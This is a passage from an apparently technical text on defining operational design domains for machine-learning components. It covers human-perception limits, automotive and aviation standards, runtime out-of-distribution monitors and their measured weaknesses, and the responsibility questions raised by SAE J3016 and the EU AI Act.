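For images, developers can sometimes use people's performance to set the boundary. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) starts from the principle that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either. By contrast, an ODD that excludes "poor visibility" leaves the boundary open to argument.

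The researchers alter ordinary photographs by steadily increasing amounts, for example by adding blur or changing the brightness. They measure how much of the original image's visual information survives each alteration. This is more useful than recording the strength of the blur, because the same blur can erase a distant cyclist and barely affect a nearby lorry. They then ask people to identify what the altered photographs show, and find how much change it takes before people do worse. They tested eight kinds of alteration with about 2,000 participants.

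In an invented example, people correctly identify 96% of the original photographs, and their accuracy falls only once more than 60% of the visual information is gone. The developers would then require the model to tolerate any loss of up to 60%. A model that identifies 90% of the originals but only 82% of the photographs altered within that limit has broken the requirement. Failing on a photograph that has lost 80% of its information would not break it, because people also struggle with such images.

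Hu and colleagues turn the limit into two requirements. The first is that the model's accuracy must not drop on photographs altered within the tolerated range. The second is that the model must give an altered photograph the same label as the original. Evaluators can check the second without a reference answer, which helps when labels are scarce or disputed. But a model that calls a bus a lorry both before and after blurring would pass, so the second requirement tests consistency, not correctness.

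The researchers applied both to 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed. Their results concern recognising objects in photographs, and the limits may not carry over to other tasks. For example, a person might recognise a road sign through fog that is too thick for them to read the number on it.

Human perception is a poor boundary for a model whose sensor can detect things the eye cannot. A thermal camera can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road where a driver would see nothing. If developers used the human limit, they would excuse the system for missing someone it could have detected. People also have little experience reading raw radar signals, so their failure to find a car in one would not show that the signal lacked the information.

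The opposite problem arises when a sensor captures less than a human eye would. A driver facing a low sun may still see the car ahead while a cheap camera records a white patch. If the participants in an experiment look at the camera's image, they will not find the car either, and under the requirement the model's miss will not count as a failure. That is reasonable for the model, since its input lacked the information, but a passenger would expect the vehicle as a whole to detect what a driver could see, so the developers would need a separate requirement for the camera.

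The method also cannot reveal things that nobody thought to test. It sets a limit for known alterations of known images, so it would not have warned anyone about electric scooters. Rain and darkness together may be worse than separate tests of each would suggest. The take-off component's inputs are an altitude and a Mach number, so a person has no picture to look at, and engineers have to set the limits from physics and flight data.

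### What technical standards require

The automotive standards are further along than the aviation ones. ISO 34503, in force since August 2023, requires the developer of an automated driving system to define its operational design domain, use that definition in safety testing, and check which parts of the domain the test scenarios cover. ISO says the standard does not specify how to monitor conditions while the vehicle is driving, so a developer can follow it and still have no reliable way to tell when the vehicle has left its domain.

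ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. In the standard's account, as Abrecht and colleagues explain it, a weakness in the design has no effect until a triggering condition exposes it. The component then gives an inadequate output, and the vehicle may behave dangerously. For instance, a model that has never seen a certain kind of stop sign may misread it. If the model mistakes the sign for another that also requires the vehicle to stop, the output is wrong but no hazard follows.

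According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks as the world changes. A developer who has tested every condition named in the ODD therefore still has to consider scenarios that nobody listed, such as the arrival of the scooters.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. While it was still under development, Kaakai and colleagues considered its definition of an ODD consistent with those in the other automotive documents. They also warned against applying automotive guidance directly to aircraft, which have different regulators and stricter assurance requirements.

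Aviation has fewer settled rules. EASA adapted the automotive definition so that an ODD describes the conditions for a particular machine learning component. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for developers. EASA says these are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but it may still apply them to an individual certification project. Stefani and colleagues write that EASA's guidelines "mandate" complete coverage, which is accurate for a project where EASA has applied them but too strong as a description of general law.

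In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications in NPA 2025-07. EASA says they respond to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and are meant to build a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is the first of two stages and that the public had three months to comment. EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

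The industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International's G-34 group and WG-114, a group within the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. The document will be called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their account of data categories as part of this work and expected the standard to adopt their terms. In 2023 they noted that no existing aviation standard set out a process for developing a component's ODD and verifying that the data cover it.

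According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first edition of the new standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It will also exclude components that need either of the two most demanding of aviation's five development assurance levels, which engineers assign by how serious a failure would be. A model whose failure could directly cause a crash would therefore normally fall outside the standard, however carefully its developers had drawn its domain.

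The committee had about 1,800 comments to address after its first ballot and missed its target of publishing in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with worked examples to follow by the end of June 2027. For now, developers of aircraft systems can use the draft's concepts to define a boundary, but they cannot claim to have followed a published standard.

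## Detecting inputs the model should not be trusted on

A model in use can receive inputs outside its specified domain, such as when a vehicle drives into snow or a clinic submits the wrong kind of scan. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, called a supervisor in some papers, which accepts or rejects inputs or predictions while the system is in use. Ideally it would reject every wrong output and nothing else. But the reference answer isn't available at that moment, so the monitor has to use something measurable, such as the model's confidence or how unusual the input looks.

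### How a monitor decides

A monitor may receive the model's input, internal values or output, readings from other sensors, or several of these. It often turns them into a single score and compares it with a threshold. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, write this as a rule for an input x, a model f, a score T and a threshold γ: reject x if T(x; f) ≤ γ, and otherwise return f(x).

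After rejecting an input, the system has to do something else, such as ask a person or disengage an autopilot. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan this response before deployment, including what to do immediately and how to correct the underlying problem.

The simplest widely used score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier produces a raw score z_c for each label c, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities:

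Q(c|x) = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

s(x) = max_c Q(c|x)

If the raw scores for three labels are 4, 2 and 0, the highest probability is 87%. If they are 2, 1.5 and 0, it is 57%. A monitor with a threshold of 70% would accept the first prediction and reject the second.

Another kind of monitor measures how far an input is from the training data. It uses the model's features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

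s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the features normally vary. A difference from the class average counts for more if it is in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 3. An input 3 units from the nearest class average scores −9 if the difference is in the first feature and −1 if it is in the second.

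Developers rarely have examples of every kind of unsafe input, so they often set the monitor's threshold using ordinary data, for example by choosing the value that accepts about 95% of ordinary inputs. This doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of unsafe inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers have usually tested monitors on whether they can separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is only a stand-in for the real goal, which is to reject wrong predictions. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

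D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

X is the set of all inputs for the task, and Ω is an oracle, an imagined function that gives the right answer for each. An input is out of model scope if the model's answer differs from Ω's. Because scope differs between models, the ideal monitor for one may be wrong for another.

An input can be in or out of distribution, and the model's output can be correct or incorrect. The table shows what a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would do in each case.

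| | Correct output | Incorrect output |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Accepts it, as it should | Accepts it, so the error gets through |
| Out of distribution | Rejects it, so a good answer is lost | Rejects it, as it should |

The boundary of the distribution is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. If a developer counts images brightened by a factor of 2 or more as out of distribution, a perfect detector will reject every image at a factor of 2, including the 80% that the network classified correctly.

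### What a perfect distribution detector misses

To test how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, the similar but more finely labelled CIFAR-100, and the SVHN house numbers) with nine sets of images that they counted as out of distribution. Three sets contained objects or scenes that the model had no label for, which they call novelty. Three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the test images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the model. They tested each of the 27 pairings with two network architectures, giving 54 scenarios.

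They then used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect distribution detector, which rejected every image from the out-of-distribution set and accepted all the others. They measured its recall, the share of the model's errors that it rejected. The median recall across the 18 novelty scenarios was below 0.93, even though novelty should be the easiest case because every answer to a novel image is wrong. In at least half of those scenarios, then, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed an even larger share in the altered and adversarial sets, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

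Recall depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a model gets 6.3% of ordinary images wrong and the test has 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 novel images. A perfect novelty detector catches all 10,000 errors on novel images but misses 630 on ordinary ones, so its recall is 94%. With only 100 novel images, it catches 100 errors and still misses 630, so its recall is 14%. In a system that seldom receives novel inputs, even a perfect novelty detector could therefore catch a much smaller share of errors than the published recall.

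Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of feature values seen in training and rejects anything beyond it, had the highest recall for model errors but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who compared monitors only on the usual test could therefore have overlooked it. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Developers without examples of unsafe inputs would find it hard to choose that threshold, so they would probably get worse results with these monitors.

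The distinction also suggested a small improvement. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and developers normally include such images when they teach a monitor what is safe. Leaving them out raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

Zhu and colleagues found that the ranking of two monitors could reverse depending on which test images counted as in distribution. They measured how many unfamiliar images a monitor wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Maximum softmax probability did 27.5% worse than a newer method called GradNorm when all the ordinary test images counted as in distribution, but 16.6% better when only correctly classified images counted. Across 45 classifiers, this simple score often matched or beat newer ones, and some methods that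 worked best on one classifier almost failed on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar result for 56 models, where the pairing of model and monitor accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance. A good published score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work with a different model.

### Who plays the oracle?

Guérin and colleagues say that model scope is "defined unambiguously" and is easy to measure because researchers have labelled datasets. But the definition requires a right answer Ω(x) for every input, and one photograph in their paper may not have one. It shows a dog brightened so heavily that it is hard to make out, and they ask whether the image is "still a dog". If it is, the network's answer of "plane" is an error, but otherwise the task may have no right answer for that image.

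An ambiguous input has more than one possible label, so Ω(x) has no single value. Someone has to decide what the model should do with it, and that decision changes the monitor's score. The 100-item test described earlier had 80 clear items and 20 on which annotators split 60 to 40. Model S gave the minority label on six of the split items. Suppose a monitor rejects all 20 split items and accepts the rest.

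| Correct response to a split item | Errors by Model S | Errors caught | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority label | 6 | 6 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Either label | 0 | None to catch | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Referral to a person | 20 | 20 | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The model and the monitor each behave the same way across all three rows. The monitor is excellent or useless depending on what the specification requires for ambiguous inputs, and the oracle was supposed to make it unnecessary to decide that.

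Invalid inputs are easier to handle, at least in theory. Guérin and colleagues treat any answer to an image without a valid label as an error, which is sensible for a model that cannot refuse to answer. But someone has to decide which inputs have no valid label. In the study of test generators described earlier, people often disagreed about whether a generated house number was valid.

Wrong reference answers distort the measurement too. If a model correctly identifies a bagel that the dataset labels as dough, a monitor that rejects the prediction is counted as catching an error.

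Zhu and colleagues are more explicit about the human role: they want monitors to reject predictions that do not match "human expectations", which they represent with annotators' labels. This does not settle whose expectations count when annotators disagree. Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, later called the definition of model scope "purely theoretical" because it requires knowing the true answer for every possible input.

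These problems do not make distribution detection a better target, because the labels on clear images are good enough to show that models make errors on familiar inputs and succeed on some unfamiliar ones. But researchers who measure model scope need to say how they treated ambiguous and invalid inputs, as they would when reporting accuracy.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes counting an input as out of model scope if the model's internal values lack the meaningful features on which its predictions have been shown to rely. This definition does not depend on the right answer, so a monitor could check it while the system is running. However, a model might have all the expected features and still be wrong, so developers would need reference answers to measure how well the check predicts errors.

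### Making ambiguous images on purpose

Standard test sets contain few clearly ambiguous images, which makes it hard to test whether monitors can detect them. Weiss and colleagues built a program called AmbiGuess to generate such images.

AmbiGuess uses autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from those numbers. The published datasets use two numbers per image, so each image becomes a point on a plane. Images of the same digit tend to form a cluster, and decoding a point between two clusters can produce an image with features of both digits.

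Weiss and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, because if one autoencoder learned all ten digits, the path from the 0s to the 7s might pass through the 4s. During training, a discriminator network helps push the two classes into separate clusters, with a gap between them where the ambiguous images should be.

The discriminator also supplies the labels by estimating how well a point fits each class. AmbiGuess scales the two values to add up to 1, so 0.3 and 0.2 would become probabilities of 60% and 40%. To get a varied set, it divides the gap into a grid, drops the cells whose centres are not ambiguous enough, and samples more often from cells where a small movement changes the image a lot. For the test sets, it keeps only images whose two probabilities differ by 25 percentage points or less, so the most uneven split is 62.5% to 37.5%.

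Weiss and colleagues generated 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images for each of two collections, MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags). They trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. On the ambiguous digits, the classifiers' first choice was right 53% of the time, and one of their top two choices was right 98% of the time, roughly as expected if two labels were almost equally likely.

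These results are weaker evidence than they seem that people would find the images ambiguous, because the classifiers had learned from images that AmbiGuess had labelled. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits picked the two intended labels as their top two for 32% of the ambiguous digits, compared with 95% for those trained on the mixture. Weiss and colleagues expected lower scores because the images were unfamiliar to these classifiers. That is plausible, but only people could confirm that the images support two labels, and the study included no experiment with human participants. The researchers looked through 300 images from each test set and thought that few of the digits were bad. One bad example was supposed to be a 0 or a 1, but most people would read it as a 0. Many of the clothing images combine objects that nobody would confuse in real life, such as a shoe and a bag.

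### Sixteen monitors and four kinds of difficult input

Weiss and colleagues used these images to compare 16 monitors. They also tested adversarial images, corrupted images (with noise, for example) and invalid images. For the invalid images, they gave clothing to the digit classifiers and digits to the clothing classifiers. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a monitor scores a random difficult image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The table gives results for three of the monitors, with digits first and clothing second.

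| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

The softmax monitor was best at detecting ambiguity because the model's highest label probability falls when it divides probability between labels, as it does for an image that could be a 3 or an 8. A digit classifier shown a shoe may not divide its probability this way. It may map the shoe close to the features of one digit and become confident in that label. An adversary who makes stronger changes to an image can also push the model's confidence in a wrong label close to 100%.

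The Mahalanobis monitor flags inputs with unfamiliar features. It worked well on shoes and corrupted digits but not on ambiguous images, because the researchers had deliberately included similar images in the training data. That would explain a score near chance, but the monitor scored 0.31, well below chance, because it usually rated the ambiguous images as more normal than real ones. This may be because images from an autoencoder vary less than real handwriting, but the study did not test that explanation.

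The autoencoder monitor, like the automated validators described earlier, rejects images that it cannot rebuild accurately. When trained on digits, it detected clothing almost perfectly. But an autoencoder trained on detailed clothing images can also rebuild simple digits, so it detected them no better than chance.

Developers may therefore need more than one monitor. Using two could also help explain an alarm. Low confidence with familiar features suggests ambiguity, while unfamiliar features suggest that the image comes from outside the model's domain. The explanation would still be rough. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that detectors for CIFAR-10 separate unfamiliar images from ordinary ones but score different kinds of unfamiliar image similarly. In the ultrasound example, a high distance score might not distinguish an implant from a photograph that is not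 an ultrasound, although the two call for different responses.

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are tiny, greyscale and divided into ten classes. Weiss and colleagues chose them partly because with them they could keep the causes of difficulty apart, and they accept that the results may not carry over to harder tasks. A real scan can be blurred, unusual and ambiguous at once. Real training sets also seldom include thousands of deliberately ambiguous images, so a distance monitor might react to an ambiguous scan only because such scans are rare in the training data. In practice, alarms for unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs may be harder to tell apart than they were in this study.

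### Are these monitors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that choosing a better score does not solve the problem. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. Its confidence shows whether it can choose between "cat" and "dog", and its features show whether the input resembles the training data in the respects it happened to learn. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

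To demonstrate the problem with features, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis monitor had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. For confidence scores, they used photographs from ImageNet that contain objects from several classes. These images are in distribution, but models often have low confidence in any one label for them. The scores separated them from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. This resembles the weakness that Weiss and colleagues found, but in larger networks and with real photographs.

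Confident errors were common. Across 14 models, monitors based on output scores accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

Some evidence shows that being out of distribution is a poor definition of a dangerous input. A language model trained on MNLI, one of the inference collections described earlier, accepted more than 95% of items from SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to detect unfamiliar data, but SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of those items correctly. The researchers similarly say in their recommendations that developers may often prefer a model that copes with a mild change to a monitor that rejects it.

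They also examined several proposed solutions. One is to train the model to be unsure about a collection of outside images. This helped with most of the unfamiliar classes they tested, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Another is to add an "other" class. When they taught a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", it recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

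Measuring epistemic uncertainty, which comes from insufficient learning, doesn't solve the problem either. With enough pictures of cats and dogs, a model becomes almost certain about how to separate them, so its epistemic uncertainty may be low even when the input is a picture of an aeroplane.

A natural alternative is a generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution. Li and colleagues object that this differs from the probability that the input came from outside that distribution. In one of their examples, ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and outside data follow an equally wide curve centred on 2. The values 1 and −1 are equally probable under the ordinary curve, so a score based on that curve is the same for both. But 1 is equally probable under both curves, whereas −1 is about 55 times more probable under the ordinary one. Telling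 them apart requires some information about the outside data, which developers often don't have.

Li and colleagues call some of the errors irreducible. They estimated these errors by training a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor would have. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUC was more than 5 points below perfect. This is strong evidence that the features lack some of the necessary information, but the result applies to a linear classifier using one layer of the network. A monitor that used other layers, or the image itself, might do better.

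Published responses have mostly agreed about the problem but differ on how to fix it. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which concerns recordings of the brain's electrical activity, supports the criticism of classifier-based monitors. It reports that only generative methods protected against model failure by flagging unfamiliar samples, and it recommends combining them with classifier-based ones. This is a more favourable view of generative models than Li and colleagues took, at least for this kind of data.

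*CORE* (2026) more directly challenges the idea that classifiers cannot supply the needed information, although it is not framed as a reply. It separates a network's features into the part that determines its confidence and a leftover part, and finds that the leftover part helps identify unfamiliar inputs. Combining the two gave the highest average AUC of the methods compared, 84.9% across five settings. This still leaves many errors and does not show that the method would recognise every new kind of input.

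Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different problem as complementary to the one Li and colleagues identified. A detector of unfamiliar documents had an AUC of only 0.326 because memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, had leaked into the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUC rose to 0.911. The detector had correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test had labeled them unfamiliar. This mistake probably does not explain Li and colleagues' results, because a check of 24 standard dataset pairs raised one alarm, which Balachandran attributes to a difficult pair rather than a leak.

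### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues combined three kinds of monitor in the runway-detection system described earlier. The first checks the declared domain by comparing the aircraft's position and angles, taken from other sensors, with the permitted landing cone. It can reject an image before the model processes it.

If the image passes the first monitor, a second checks whether it resembles the training data. This monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is too extreme. It does not use the model's internal values, so an alarm depends only on the image and not on how the model interpreted it.

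The model then looks for the runway, and a third monitor, called the model-scope monitor, compares the model's internal values with those from correct detections in training. It can only look for signs of an error, since nobody has the right answer during a landing.

The researchers tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box whose overlap with the reference box was below 0.7. The usual threshold is 0.5, so part of the error rate comes from their stricter one. The table gives shares of all the images.

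| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Declared domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Data distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

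By these figures, the three monitors did only a little better than random rejection. They rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2%. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of the whole test set. The model-scope monitor was the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejected on its own were errors. For the other two, the figure was about 22%, close to the overall error rate.

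This comparison is not entirely fair to the domain monitor. If an aircraft is outside the landing cone, the model was never required to find the runway, so rejecting the image is correct even if the model happens to find it. In the table, that rejection counts against the monitor. To learn whether the monitor enforces the declared domain, a developer would need to count the images it wrongly placed inside or outside that domain.

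A second test used corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The distribution monitor rejected all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. Dario and colleagues suggest that corruption also disturbs the internal values the model-scope monitor depends on, which is a good reason to check the image first. But with moderate frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the distribution monitor was unreliable, catching errors on only 6.0%.

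In the thickest fog, the distribution monitor caught nearly all the errors but also rejected correct outputs on 66.6% of the images. Dario and colleagues count these rejections as lost availability, although their declared domain excludes fog. The domain monitor could not reject the foggy images because it checked only the aircraft's position and angles. The distribution monitor therefore incidentally enforced the exclusion of fog, and many of its apparent false alarms were correct rejections under the system's specification.

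## Who answers for errors outside the declared domain

Many systems have no monitor to detect when they leave their operational design domain (ODD), and even a monitor can miss the exit. If a system makes a mistake outside the domain and someone gets hurt, its developers can reply that they never promised it would work there. People disagree about how far this excuses them. Some hold that no requirements apply to a component outside its declared domain. Others want the system to detect that it is leaving the domain and respond safely, or want developers held responsible for any use they could have foreseen, whatever domain they declared.

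### Holding developers to what they declared

If the declaration determines who answers for errors, it works like a contract. The maker of the take-off component described earlier promised correct outputs up to Mach 0.4, so an aircraft manufacturer that installs it in a faster cargo aircraft has to answer for errors above that speed. The best argument for this rule is that nobody can test a component in every condition. A supplier that tests one range thoroughly and states its limits gives customers something they can rely on. If it had to answer for uses it had ruled out, it would have less reason to state those limits clearly.

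The main objection is that a developer could improve its record by shrinking the domain on paper. Suppose a company's delivery vehicles have 20 collisions in a million miles, 12 of them during the 100,000 miles they drive in rain. The company rewrites the ODD to exclude rain, but the vehicles still drive in rain. The new domain includes only 8 collisions in 900,000 miles, so the reported rate falls from 20 per million miles to about 9, although the vehicles collide as often as before.

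A company is less tempted to exclude conditions from the declared domain if it has to enforce the boundary. For example, excluding rain reduces revenue if the company's vehicles have to stop whenever it rains. An exclusion that appears only in a manual costs the company almost nothing, because customers can keep using the product in the excluded conditions.

### Requiring a safe exit

A duty to detect when the system is outside its declared domain would remove most of that temptation, since a developer that excluded rain would also have to make the vehicle stop or hand over control in the rain. The case for such a duty is that developers know a system's limits better than its users do, and that the system often has the information needed to recognise them. For example, a car with satellite positioning and a map can identify the type of road it is on, while its driver may not remember which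 roads the owner's manual excludes.

Nobody can build a monitor that notices every exit from the declared domain. The three monitors tested on landing images missed about half of the errors between them. When developers have overlooked a relevant condition, such as air temperature in the take-off example, the system may not measure anything that would reveal the problem. Developers therefore can't meet a duty to detect every exit, and if they only have to make reasonable efforts, someone must still decide how many missed exits are reasonable. Detection also helps only if a safe response exists, and an aircraft halfway through take-off may not have one.

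### Answering for foreseeable use

A developer can often predict that people will use its product outside the declared domain, and it may be able to prevent this more cheaply than anyone else. Such use can also harm people who never agreed to the limits. It is hard to see, for example, why a sentence in a car's manual should reduce what the manufacturer owes a pedestrian hit by the car.

But almost any misuse looks foreseeable once it has happened. A car manufacturer can foresee that some of its customers will drive drunk, but few people would hold it responsible for every crash those drivers cause. If it had to pay for those crashes, it would pass the cost on to careful customers or withdraw a feature that helped most of them. A developer's responsibility then depends on which foreseeable uses it could reasonably have been expected to deal with.

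A legal system can apply different rules to different relationships. It can make a component supplier liable to an aircraft manufacturer only for errors within the component's declared domain, and make the manufacturer liable to an injured passenger for errors in any foreseeable use.

### Who has to notice the limit in an automated car

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5. The table shows how the roles change from Level 1 upwards.

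| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who watches for the limits of the ODD | Who responds at the limits or after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver, with help with either steering or speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | The driver, who supervises while the system steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The system | The user, when the system asks |
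| 4 | The system | The system | The system |
| 5 | The system | Nobody, since the ODD has no limits | The system |

The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A driver using a Level 2 feature has to judge whether the road is suitable and keep watching it. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* and Alibaba Cloud reproduce the standard's more detailed list of roles for Level 3, where the system lets the driver switch it on only inside its ODD. The system must also detect when it is about to exceed those limits and ask the user to take over in good time. The user can stop supervising but must be ready to respond.

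The response at the limit is called the fallback. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, describes two forms. A person can take over the driving, or the person or system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state, such as being parked on the hard shoulder, that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

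It is less clear how safe the stop has to be, and a post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses the ambiguity of the term. J3016 allows a vehicle either to stop in its current path or to leave the traffic, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, gives the example of a car that develops a fault on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 3 car may sometimes be able to pull over, but it can't guarantee this, so it needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system has to perform the fallback itself.

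J3016 therefore makes the system responsible for noticing the domain's boundary at Levels 3 and 4, and the driver responsible at lower levels. It is a recommended practice, not a law, and does not determine who pays after a crash. A feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, so a manufacturer can leave the monitoring to the driver by offering a capable system as Level 2. The definitions may change, since the joint international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is marked for revision.

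### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act calls a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market a "provider", and an organisation that uses one a "deployer". *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose includes instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales material. A company that advertises its software for use at night would therefore struggle to rely on a line in the manual that excludes night-time use.

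The EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Act's definition of intended purpose names the provider, so White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) seems to overstate the problem when it says the misuse definition doesn't explain whether the provider, the deployer or someone else determines the intention. But the Act gives no test for which behaviour is predictable enough to count.

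The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so bad results in some other use do not count as bad performance. The provider of a high-risk system must still assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, under Article 9 in the text collected by ETO, a research project at Georgetown University. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the foreseeable circumstances in which those risks arise, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions.

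A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists three ways in which this happens:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

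CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's office screens CVs with it anyway. Under a rule that one lawyer quoted there calls a "massive time bomb", the customer could become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system without realising it.

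When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider normally has to cooperate, which includes telling the deployer about known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company can therefore reduce its obligations with a written restriction, even if it expects some customers to ignore it. Even a sincere restriction leaves the customer with less information about how the system fails.

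A simpler kind of misuse may not transfer the provider's duties. Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk diagnostic tool on children, although it is intended for adults, and does not alter the software. The rule about changing a system's purpose does not apply, because the system was already high-risk. The rule about substantial modification does not apply either, because it requires a change to the system itself. The hospital has probably broken its duty to follow the instructions, but it does not obviously become the provider.

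Most of these duties are not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, and Article 2 exempts them from most of the Act's direct requirements. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system that serves only convenience or efficiency, with no safety-related use, no longer counts as a safety component. The purpose a provider declares can thus affect whether the high-risk duties apply.

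### Foreseeable use in EU product liability law

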